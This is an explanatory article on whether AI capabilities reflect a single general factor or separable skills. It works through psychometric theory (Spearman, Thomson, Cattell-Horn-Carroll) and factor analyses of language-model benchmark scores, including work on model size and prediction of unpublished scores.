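# Whether AI capabilities are general or cluster into separable skills

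## What it means for abilities to be general

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is, on average, also somewhat quicker at arithmetic and somewhat better at completing patterns of abstract shapes. When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. They summarise it with a general factor, usually written *g*, which is a single statistical dimension on which every test in the set has a positive weight. Researchers have begun to look for the same pattern in AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in place of mental tests. If models that score higher at mathematics also score higher at programming, law and biology, one number may describe each model well enough. Otherwise, anyone choosing a model has to look at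 each skill separately.

The pattern entered psychology with *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics at a preparatory school with their musical ability and with how fine a difference in pitch they could hear. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative, down to −1, when one tends to fall as the other rises. All fifteen correlations among Spearman's six measures were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with hearing differences in pitch.

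Spearman concluded that dissimilar kinds of intellectual work correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses leave open whether there is one function or several, which is what most of the later argument was about. The evidence was thin by later standards, since the chief correlation in the series came from 22 pupils, and Spearman called for far more data before anyone accepted the law as general.

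Psychologists have since estimated how much of the variance in test scores between people a single component captures. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual figure, typically 40 to 60%. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, give a lower range of about 25 to 50%, depending on who takes the tests and which tests they take. Part of the gap probably comes from method, because two different techniques are loosely described in the same way.

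### From a table of correlations to a factor

Both techniques start from a score matrix, a table with one row per test-taker and one column per test. Principal component analysis (PCA) first rescales each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so four tests have a total variance of 4. PCA then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most across test-takers, with the squared weights required to add up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. PCA next finds the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and continues this way until the eigenvalues add up to 4. The first eigenvalue divided by the number of tests is the share of the variance explained by the first component. A test's loading measures how strongly the test is related to a component, and is commonly expressed as the correlation between the two.

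Suppose every pair of four tests correlates at 0.6. Because the correlations are all equal, the first component gives each test the same weight, one half. The variance of the weighted sum is then a quarter of the sum of all entries in the correlation table. The table has four 1s on the diagonal (each test with itself) and twelve entries of 0.6, which add up to 11.2, so the variance is 2.8. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so this one component explains 70% of it.

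The tests might instead form two pairs, say two verbal and two spatial, with correlations of 0.8 within a pair and 0.2 across pairs. Equal weights still give the most variable sum, with an eigenvalue of 2.2. The difference between the verbal and spatial scores also varies a good deal, with an eigenvalue of 1.4.

| Correlations among four tests | Eigenvalues | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |
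| All 0.6 | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.8 within pairs, 0.2 across | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 55% |

In the paired case, every correlation is positive and all four tests load positively on the first component, yet a second dimension explains more than a third of the variance. The first component's 55% is well within the usual human range, so a figure of that size can't show on its own that one dimension is enough. A short battery also makes any general factor look stronger. With four completely unrelated tests, as in the top row, the first component still explains 25% of the variance, while with ten it would explain 10%.

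Factor analysis, unlike PCA, models each score as an unobserved factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test, which includes measurement error. With one factor, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings. When every correlation is 0.6, each loading is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77, and the factor accounts for 60% of the variance. PCA gave 70% on the same table because it does not separate out the remainder, so its first component includes some of it. Using real data from seven cognitive tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study, De la Fuente and colleagues found that the first component accounted for 35.8% of the variance and the general factor for 26.5%.

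We can also use the product rule to check whether a single factor explains all the correlations. If it does, then for tests 1 to 4, the correlation of 1 with 2 times that of 3 with 4 must equal the correlation of 1 with 3 times that of 2 with 4. Both products are 0.36 in the uniform table, but they are 0.64 and 0.04 in the paired table, so no choice of loadings on a single factor can produce the paired table. Spearman based a test for the general factor on this equality.

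Real scores also contain luck, so an analyst needs a rule for how many factors to keep. An old rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. This keeps too many factors, because the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 whenever the tests show any correlation, and with twenty test-takers, unrelated tests will often correlate at 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. Parallel analysis accounts for these chance correlations. The analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, which removes any real link between tests, then computes the eigenvalues. After repeating this many times, the analyst keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues in the original data are larger than those from the shuffled data. A second eigenvalue of 1.4 would pass easily with scores from a thousand people, but could well be noise with scores from ten AI models. This matters because AI studies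 are often small (Krakauer's has 39 models, many of them with missing scores).

### Broad and narrow abilities

Human data look more like the paired table than the uniform one. As early as 1904, Spearman found that the general function could not account for roughly a quarter of what two Latin exercises had in common, and the same was true of two French exercises.

The psychologist John Carroll later surveyed the accumulated factor analyses and arranged the results as a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the base. Combined with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, this hierarchy became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Its best-known broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which people use on problems where prior knowledge helps little, and crystallised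 ability, the store of learned knowledge and the skill of applying it. Others include processing speed and short-term memory. Analysts typically fit four or five broad abilities, though Horn opposed adding a general factor above them.

The hierarchy means that AI capabilities can have both a strong general factor and strong group factors beneath it, so "one general factor" and "several separate skills" are only partly competing descriptions. Whether the general factor is enough depends on how detailed a prediction someone needs.

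### Why one factor need not be one cause

When all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component always has all-positive loadings. This is a theorem about positive matrices, so it holds whether the data come from tests, stock prices or the weather. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore argue in *What Is IQ?* that *g*, as a statistic, is a sophisticated way of restating that the tests correlate. Factor analysis has not established the further claim that *g* is why they correlate. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which analysts compute from income, education and social standing. Nobody supposes that people have high incomes because of their high socioeconomic status. Psychologists call such a factor formative, since its parts make it up, while a reflective factor is one that produces the scores.

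Spearman and, much later, Arthur Jensen took the reflective view. Jensen called *g* "a source of variance in performance". Supporters have proposed many candidates for what *g* physically is, including mental energy, speed of processing, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency, but none is generally accepted. Still, two findings support the view. General factors extracted from quite different test batteries correlate above 0.95, as one would expect if they all measured the same thing. De la Fuente and colleagues also found a genetic general factor that accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in their seven tests, ranging from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test of executive functioning. Neither finding is decisive. Kovacs and Conway accept the agreement between batteries but argue that any index averaged over enough abilities will agree with any other. Genes that act on a few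 widely used processes would also produce a shared genetic dimension.

Godfrey Thomson used dice to challenge Spearman's inference. In Thomson's *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), each of ten imaginary "tests" is the total of a particular set of dice, and tests correlate because some dice count towards more than one of them. If one test uses 20 dice, another uses 21, and they share 5, the correlation is 5 divided by the square root of 20 × 21, or 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five tests, so there was no general factor. The expected correlations were still all positive, and they differed from those of a true one-factor arrangement by only 0.016 on average, too little to detect even with a thousand subjects. Thomson and some students then threw the dice for a class of 36 imaginary boys, and the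 results met Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson concluded that general ability might still exist, but that the correlations could not prove it.

This grew into the sampling theory of intelligence, in which the mind has many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on some of them. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) report three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they ought to draw on few bonds. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while tests as similar as repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Finally, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory seems to predict general decline.

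*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) makes the more basic objection that the bonds in Thomson's mature theory are general ability divided into parts and renamed. In that theory any bond can help with any test, and the correlation between a test that draws on a share *p* of the bonds and one that draws on a share *q* is the square root of *p* × *q*. This is the product rule for a single factor, with the square roots of the shares as loadings. The objection seems right about the mature theory but is weaker against the 1916 dice model, in which no element could help with more than half of the tests.

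Van der Maas and colleagues offer an account in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping one another to grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrow the mathematics of ecosystems. Each process *x*ᵢ grows according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + (*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

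where *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, *K*ᵢ is the ceiling that the process would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the help that process *j* gives to process *i*. They simulated 1,000 people with sixteen processes each and drew every ceiling independently, so that no common cause existed. With *M* at zero the final abilities were uncorrelated. With every *M*ᵢⱼ at 0.05 the correlations came out near 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. A separate run with no mutual help, but with ceilings that were themselves correlated at 0.5, gave practically the same picture. When the help was stronger inside four clusters of processes than between them, four group factors appeared under a general one, as in human data.

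In this model, two people can reach the same high total for different reasons, one through a high ceiling for memory and the other through a high ceiling for language, so there is no single quantity for a biologist to find. The model also fits the fact that test scores in the first three years of life barely predict adult scores. However, *M* has not been measured. The simulation proves that mutual help is sufficient to produce a general factor, but not that it produced the one seen in people.

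Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory locates the overlap between tests in executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and protect information from distraction. Most tests draw on a set of these processes, along with verbal, spatial or other processes specific to the test, but no single process has to be involved in every test. In Thomson's model the bonds add up, but here the executive processes act as a bottleneck, so a strong spatial ability cannot make up for their failure. This explains two findings that a common cause alone does not. Correlations between tests are weaker among people of high ability, whose executive processes seldom limit them, and a person's worst performances predict *g* better than their best ones do. Kovacs and Conway concede that their description of the executive processes is still rather broad, which makes the theory less precise than its mathematics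 suggests.

More data of the same kind will not settle this. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, fitted a modern version of Thomson's model and found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different accounts of the brain. Shalizi (2010), in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, agrees that correlations cannot distinguish them but suggests a possible test, which is still only an idea. If a few factors generate many scores, the expected scores must lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, while a model with more abilities than tests seems to impose no such limit.

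Experiments that improve one ability and leave the rest alone are more promising, because the theories predict different results. If a common cause fully explains the pattern, practice on one test should do little for the others. If abilities strengthen one another, the gain should spread. If tests share processes, the gain should spread to other tests only to the extent that they use the same processes. Psychologists can try this on people only within narrow limits, but developers retrain AI models all the time. Scores on different tests are also all positively correlated across these models, and the dispute has returned with two competing explanations: a "deep" one, in which the models have one underlying capability, and a "contingent" one, in which developers happen to improve many skills together.

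### Three questions in one word

People use "general" to mean three different things when they discuss abilities. In psychology, as Krakauer points out, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities and not simply the number of abilities. For AI, the equivalent question is whether scores on different tasks correlate across systems. People who discuss AI often mean the number of kinds of task one system can do. Many of them also have in mind transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

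An invented example shows how they differ. Bundles A, B and C are successive products from one company. Each contains four separate programs, and the company spends more on all four every year. Networks P, Q, R and S come from four different companies. Each is a single system that can also write letters, summarise contracts and do a hundred other things, but each company has neglected a different subject.

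| System | Chess | Translation | Arithmetic | Image labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Bundle B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Bundle C | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Network P | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Network Q | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Network R | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Network S | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Every pair of tests correlates at exactly 1 across the three bundles, and a general factor explains all of the variance. Yet each bundle can do only four things, and improving its chess program does not improve its translation. Across the four networks, every pair of tests correlates at −0.33, so there is no positive manifold and no general factor, yet each network is far broader than any bundle. Training could also transfer freely between skills within a network, so that training in arithmetic raised its chess score, but we could not tell this from the table.

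The networks look so ungeneral because a factor describes differences between test-takers and leaves out whatever they all do equally well. Nearly every adult can recognise a face and follow a conversation. These are remarkable abilities, but they contribute little to *g* because people differ so little in them. A factor therefore depends on the population as much as on the tests. Combining the bundles and the networks in one score matrix makes all the correlations positive, because the networks outscore the bundles on nearly every test.

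Correlations also ignore how hard each test is. Suppose a developer's three latest models score 60, 75 and 90 on competition mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on reading the time from a picture of a clock. The correlation is again perfect, but the newest model still fails at something most schoolchildren can do. Such unevenness in what an AI system can do is called jaggedness, especially when tasks that look equally hard to people give very different results. A strong general factor across models is compatible with severe jaggedness in every one of them. Detecting jaggedness requires a capability profile, which is a set of separate ability scores for a single system, on scales that make a 15 on one ability comparable with a 90 on another.

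## The first factor analyses of language models, and the effect of model size

Factor analysis needs scores from many test-takers, and until large language models appeared, there were too few capable AI systems to provide them. These models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions, summarise articles or write code. By 2023, one public leaderboard listed more than a thousand of them with their scores on the same tests.

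### From three factors to one, and then a compromise

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied the scores of 29 models on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a public collection of test results. They dropped tasks with many missing scores, a near-duplicate, and a few with no clear link to a mental ability. The models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Correlations between the tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56.

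Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from these scores. Comprehension covered tasks such as summarising BBC articles and answering questions about a passage. Reasoning covered school mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles. Core language modelling reflected how accurately a model predicts the next word of ordinary English. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. Their correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

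The case for treating reasoning and language modelling as separate abilities rests partly on instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), plausibly because tuning pulls a model away from imitating ordinary text. But much of this result depends on three instruction-tuned models, all versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Two of them have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, while no other model scores above 1.04, and these two account for nearly four fifths of the variance in reasoning. The third, a much smaller model, scores −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variance there.

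The statistical fit was also poor, at 0.70 on an index that runs from 0 to 1 and that psychologists usually want above 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples, and got nearly the same three groups of tasks. This is some reassurance about the method but not about the sample, since both analyses used the same 29 models.

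Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed far more models and reached the opposite conclusion. Ilić used all 1,232 models then listed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published the scores of freely downloadable models on a fixed set of tests. Most of the tests were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from marketing to virology. Ilić removed the subjects on which too many models scored close to chance, which left 22 tests, 19 of them from MMLU. Scores on the remaining tests had an average correlation of 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the variance.

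Parallel analysis favoured keeping two factors, but Ilić kept one. The second factor would have raised the variance explained from 85.4% to only 87%. It correlated at 0.8 with the first, and the only test that loaded mainly on it was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. One factor again explained 85% of the variance in a separate set of 88 models and ten tests from an older leaderboard called GLUE.

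Ilić also split randomly chosen leaderboard tests into two sets of ten and repeated this 100 times. The general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average. Such agreement between different test batteries is one of the better arguments for *g* in people, but it is weaker evidence here because both sets consisted almost entirely of subjects from one exam, in one format.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac then joined Ilić for a more careful study of the same leaderboard, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). They downloaded 3,862 models in March 2024. Anyone can take a popular model, train it a little more and upload it under a new name, so a leaderboard may count practically the same model dozens of times. Ilić and Gignac removed models with nearly identical scores, then models that had disappeared from the site, then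 models of equal size with similar names, which left 591.

They chose twelve tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, but the four abilities did not appear. The planned model, with a general factor above the four, produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one factor and with two factors both fitted badly.

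The structure that did fit had a general factor for all twelve tests, a group factor shared only by the knowledge and reading tests, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after seeing the data, so it still needs to be confirmed on other language models.

The two papers share a preprint record, and later papers sometimes attribute one paper's figures to the other. The 85% figure comes from Ilić's analysis of 1,232 unfiltered models, and the 66% figure comes from Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models.

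### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when all three studies are compared using the same measure. An equally weighted sum of *n* standardised tests, with squared weights that add up to 1, has a variance of 1 + (*n* − 1) × the average correlation. The first principal component has at least as much variance as this sum, so the average correlation is enough to calculate a minimum for its share of the total variance. For the 27 tests in Burnell and colleagues' study, the minimum is 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.56, or 58% of the total variance of 27.

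| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Reported factors | Minimum share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, with 33, 31 and 17% | 58% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | One, with 85% | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor with 66%, plus a group factor | 75% |

So the data from Burnell and colleagues, known for yielding three factors, also contain a general dimension at least as large as is usual in people. The published result obscures it because they rotated their factors. Rotation redistributes the explained variance among the same number of factors so that each test loads mainly on one, which makes the factors easier to name without changing how well they fit. In the paired table of the previous section, with correlations of 0.8 within pairs and 0.2 across, rotation would give two equal factors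 correlated at 0.25, while the first component would still explain 55% of the variance. Ilić's 85% cannot be compared directly with the 33% from Burnell and colleagues, because it comes from an unrotated factor.

The choice of tests explains much of the rest. HELM directly measures next-word prediction, which instruction tuning tends to make worse, and the leaderboard studies had no similar tests. A battery of 19 subjects from one exam will show a strong general factor almost regardless of which models are tested. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Oddly, the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Each set had about 50 questions or fewer, so chance may partly explain the low correlation.

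Models' test scores generally contain less random error than people's, because models do not get tired or bored and the tests are long, with a median of about 300 questions across the twelve. Less random error raises the correlations between tests. Ilić and Gignac checked this by keeping only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, and the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. That is still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human test batteries. It is also slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 found among the verbal tests of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are perhaps the fairer comparison for systems tested only on text.

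A factor model can have a large general factor and still fit the data poorly. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) applied factor analysis to the same version of the leaderboard and got a poor fit. When the researchers tried to improve the fit, the calculation failed to converge. Ranking the language models by factor score instead of average score left the top ones in place but reordered many in the middle.

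### Ability, achievement or intelligence

Ilić had called the factor "general intelligence". Ilić and Gignac renamed it "artificial general ability", a deliberately neutral term. They did so partly because the set of tests was narrow, with none measuring spatial ability, but more because of an argument Gignac had made elsewhere with Eva Szodorai.

Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, reserve the word "intelligence" for the capacity to complete new tasks. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include the test questions or thousands of similar ones. Its score may then be more like that of a student who has worked through every past paper, which Gignac and Szodorai call "artificial achievement". They think current evidence supports achievement more than intelligence.

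The distinction goes back at least to IBM's Watson, the computer system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had built Watson for that quiz. He proposed that experts in human intelligence write new tests for such machines, and that engineers not be allowed to adapt the machines afterwards. Ilić and Gignac think that language models partly meet this condition, because developers are not supposed to train on the benchmarks. But they also note that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes that most people would easily avoid, so they lean towards caution and leave the question open.

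Factor analysis can't show whether the general factor reflects reasoning or memorised knowledge. Models that reasoned better would score higher in law, medicine and history together, but so would models that had memorised more textbooks, and either difference would strengthen the general factor.

### Is the general factor only model size?

Suppose a researcher tests all the pupils in a school, aged 5 to 15, on vocabulary, arithmetic and running. The three scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Age is a confounder, a third variable that makes two others rise and fall together. Critics suspect that size is also a confounder for language models. The largest model in the sample of Burnell and colleagues has about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest, a far wider range than the variation in size among human brains.

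Research on scaling laws has shown that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add parameters, training text and computation. All the early studies found that larger models had higher factor scores. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of size correlated with comprehension at 0.70, with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.49. Ilić found a correlation of 0.48 between size and the general factor, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54.

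Model size alone also does not explain the correlations between tests. Because model size is known, we can use it in place of the unobserved general factor and test the product rule for a single factor. For size alone to produce the average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data, it would have to correlate with each test at about 0.85 (the square root of 0.73). Yet even its correlation with the general factor was only 0.54. This figure slightly understates the relationship because it assumes a straight line, whereas the gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and gradual after that. A rank correlation, which allows for any steady rise, gave 0.62, still well short of 0.85.

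A better objection is that the number of parameters is a poor measure of scale, because a huge model trained on very little text will do badly. Researchers therefore often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied compute and factors together in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The models belonged to 21 families, each a series that one developer makes in the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The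 first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

Ruan and colleagues then related the components to compute. For a model *m* in family *f*, with training compute *C*ₘ, they proposed

*S*ₘ ≈ θ_f log *C*ₘ + ν_f

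where *S*ₘ is the model's list of component scores. The numbers θ_f and ν_f belong to the family, and describe how efficiently its developer turned computation into capability. Within a family, log compute explained more than 90% of the differences in the first component. Across families the lines did not coincide, so two models trained with equal compute could have quite different scores.

The answer to the size objection therefore depends on which models are in the score matrix. If the matrix contained only Llama 2 models, the general dimension would reflect little more than compute. With 21 model families, it also reflects how well each developer used its compute, for example by training on better text.

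To test whether the components held information beyond training compute, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted how well 30 larger models would unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many of the smaller models were already close to perfect. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute, so the components must have held information that compute did not. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well.

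They used the benchmark scores of weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, even though OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. The formula gave a lot of weight to the programming benchmark, so the smaller dimensions were useful too.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is hard to interpret and predicts poorly because it needs a separate coefficient for each pairing of family and benchmark. In their alternative, each family has a hidden profile of several skills, and extra parameters or training text raise each skill at its own rate, which is the same in every family. They fitted it to hundreds of models' scores on twelve leaderboard benchmarks and concluded that skill-specific patterns describe the data better than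 a single law. However, their method assumes some separation between skills, because they pick certain benchmarks in advance as pure measures of one skill.

Other evidence also indicates that size affects skills unequally. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), log size explained 81% of the differences between models in memorised facts, but only about half of those in linguistic competence. Scores for memorised facts also rose twice as steeply with log size. A single factor could still describe both skills, with a higher loading for factual knowledge. A single factor would be harder to fit to a change like instruction tuning, which was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling.

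### Taking size out of the scores

The most direct attempt to separate size from ability is an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). It used 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when researchers assembled it. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, working out who is lying, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two subtasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects, but only 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

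Kearns first fitted each subtask's scores with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and rises with the logarithm of model size. Size explained between 12% of the differences in models' scores (for the subtask about liars) and 52% (for one about humorous edits to names). If the subtasks had only size in common, even two as closely tied to it as the one about names would correlate at only about 0.52. The actual average correlation was 0.64.

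Kearns then subtracted each curve from the scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about as much as expected from removing a confounder. If size explains 30% of the differences on each of two tests that correlate at 0.64, the remainders should correlate at (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.49. The first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the subtraction and six after, though the sixth barely passed.

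A positive manifold of 0.48 is still about as strong as the one found in humans. It would probably be weaker if all resources were held equal, since Kearns could adjust for parameter count but not for training text. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns also did not remove near-copies, so the sample has fewer than 4,395 truly different models.

Kearns goes much further and concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by size. To test this, Kearns compared four factor models, each with five factors. Two of them let size influence the factors directly and two left it out. Within each pair, one used the raw scores and the other used scores after a logistic transformation, which reverses the S-shaped curve. Kearns proposes the model that includes both size and the transformation, and calls it the "structured capabilities model". In the model with raw scores and without size, one dominant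 factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained together. In the proposed model this factor was gone, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14%.

| Scores | Size included? | Largest factors, as shares of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

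The transformation alone split the dominant factor, and nearly the same three factors appeared whether or not the analysis included model size. These factors were still related to size, which explained 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance, compared with 47% for the original dominant factor.

The transformation has this effect because it gives more weight to differences between scores near chance or near a perfect score. On a test with four options, where guessing gives 0.25, the transformed score is essentially the logarithm of (score − 0.25) / (1 − score). A rise from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.27 to the transformed score, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.35, or from 0.90 to 0.95, adds 0.77, almost three times as much. This is reasonable if the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain. But most subtasks had only about 250 questions, so chance alone moves a score near 0.30 by around three points,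 and the transformation magnifies this noise too.

Kearns also argues from statistical fit, but the results are mixed. With transformed scores, the ordinary measures of fit were slightly better for the statistical model without size. AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward likelihood and penalise extra parameters, were much better for the one with size. This shows that size helps to predict scores, which nobody disputes, but the result would be the same if a real general ability existed and larger language models had more of it.

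A second experiment compared the predictions of the structured capabilities model with those of principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues. Kearns held out one subtask at a time, estimated each language model's abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of language models to learn how these abilities relate to the missing subtask, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model and 1.473 for principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and 70% of it came from one subtask, about working out when someone was free to do something. The structured capabilities model predicted better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. If each method were equally likely to do better on any subtask, a result at least this good would occur about 18% of the time.

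A far clearer result from the same experiment is evidence against the idea that the common factor is only size. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.561 and were worse than those of the other two methods on all 19 subtasks. The other subtasks therefore had a good deal in common with the missing one that parameter counts don't capture.

Size therefore explains a substantial part of the positive manifold in these data, but a moderate general pattern remains after accounting for size. The number of factors is much less certain. The same 19 columns of scores give one dominant factor or three sizeable ones, depending on whether the analyst transforms the scores first. The three factors could still share a higher-order general factor, because Kearns allowed them to correlate.

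Whether to remove the effect of model size from the scores depends on what someone wants to know. A buyer choosing between a small model and a large one has no reason to remove it, because the large model's advantage across many tasks is real whatever produced it. A researcher asking whether abilities belong together within a model does have a reason, but risks removing too much. If extra parameters improve one capacity that all the tests draw on, then size is a cause of the general factor, and removing its effect also removes some of the general ability. Researchers cannot tell from a leaderboard whether this is happening or whether developers with the money for large models also spend more on every skill, because both would produce the same scores.

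## Whether one or two factors still describe the models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in the early factor studies date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since released reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and have turned many models into agents that search the web, run programs and edit files over many steps. Either change could have split the general factor, because a company can now work on reasoning, coding or tool use separately. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether this has happened. One concludes that two numbers per model are enough to predict its scores on more than a hundred benchmarks, and the other concludes that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has weakened since.

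### Predicting scores that nobody has published

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and 51 of them are reasoning models. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, web search, images and long documents, among other areas. No developer reports every test, so the dataset has scores for only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%).

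Ordinary PCA needs a full table, but matrix completion estimates the empty cells from the filled ones by assuming that a few numbers per model and a few per benchmark determine the whole table. It first stretches the scale near 0 and 100, much as Kearns did, by converting *s* percent to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). It then standardises each benchmark, as PCA does, so that every score becomes a number of standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average.

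Each model has two coordinates and each benchmark has two loadings. To predict a score, we multiply each coordinate by the corresponding loading and add the two products. For a model at (1.5, −0.5) and a benchmark with loadings (0.8, 0.4), this gives 1.5 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0, or one standard deviation above average. If the benchmark's transformed scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this prediction corresponds to a raw score of 73%, compared with 50% for the average model.

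We calculate the coordinates from the scores we already have. Suppose the same model has scored 1.4 on a benchmark with loadings (1.0, 0.2) and 1.2 on one with loadings (0.6, −0.6). Only the coordinates (1.5, −0.5) produce both scores. With more known scores than coordinates, no pair will fit them all exactly, so the program picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. The loadings are also unknown at the start, so the program gives them random values, finds the best coordinates for every model, holds those fixed while it finds better loadings, and alternates until the values barely change.

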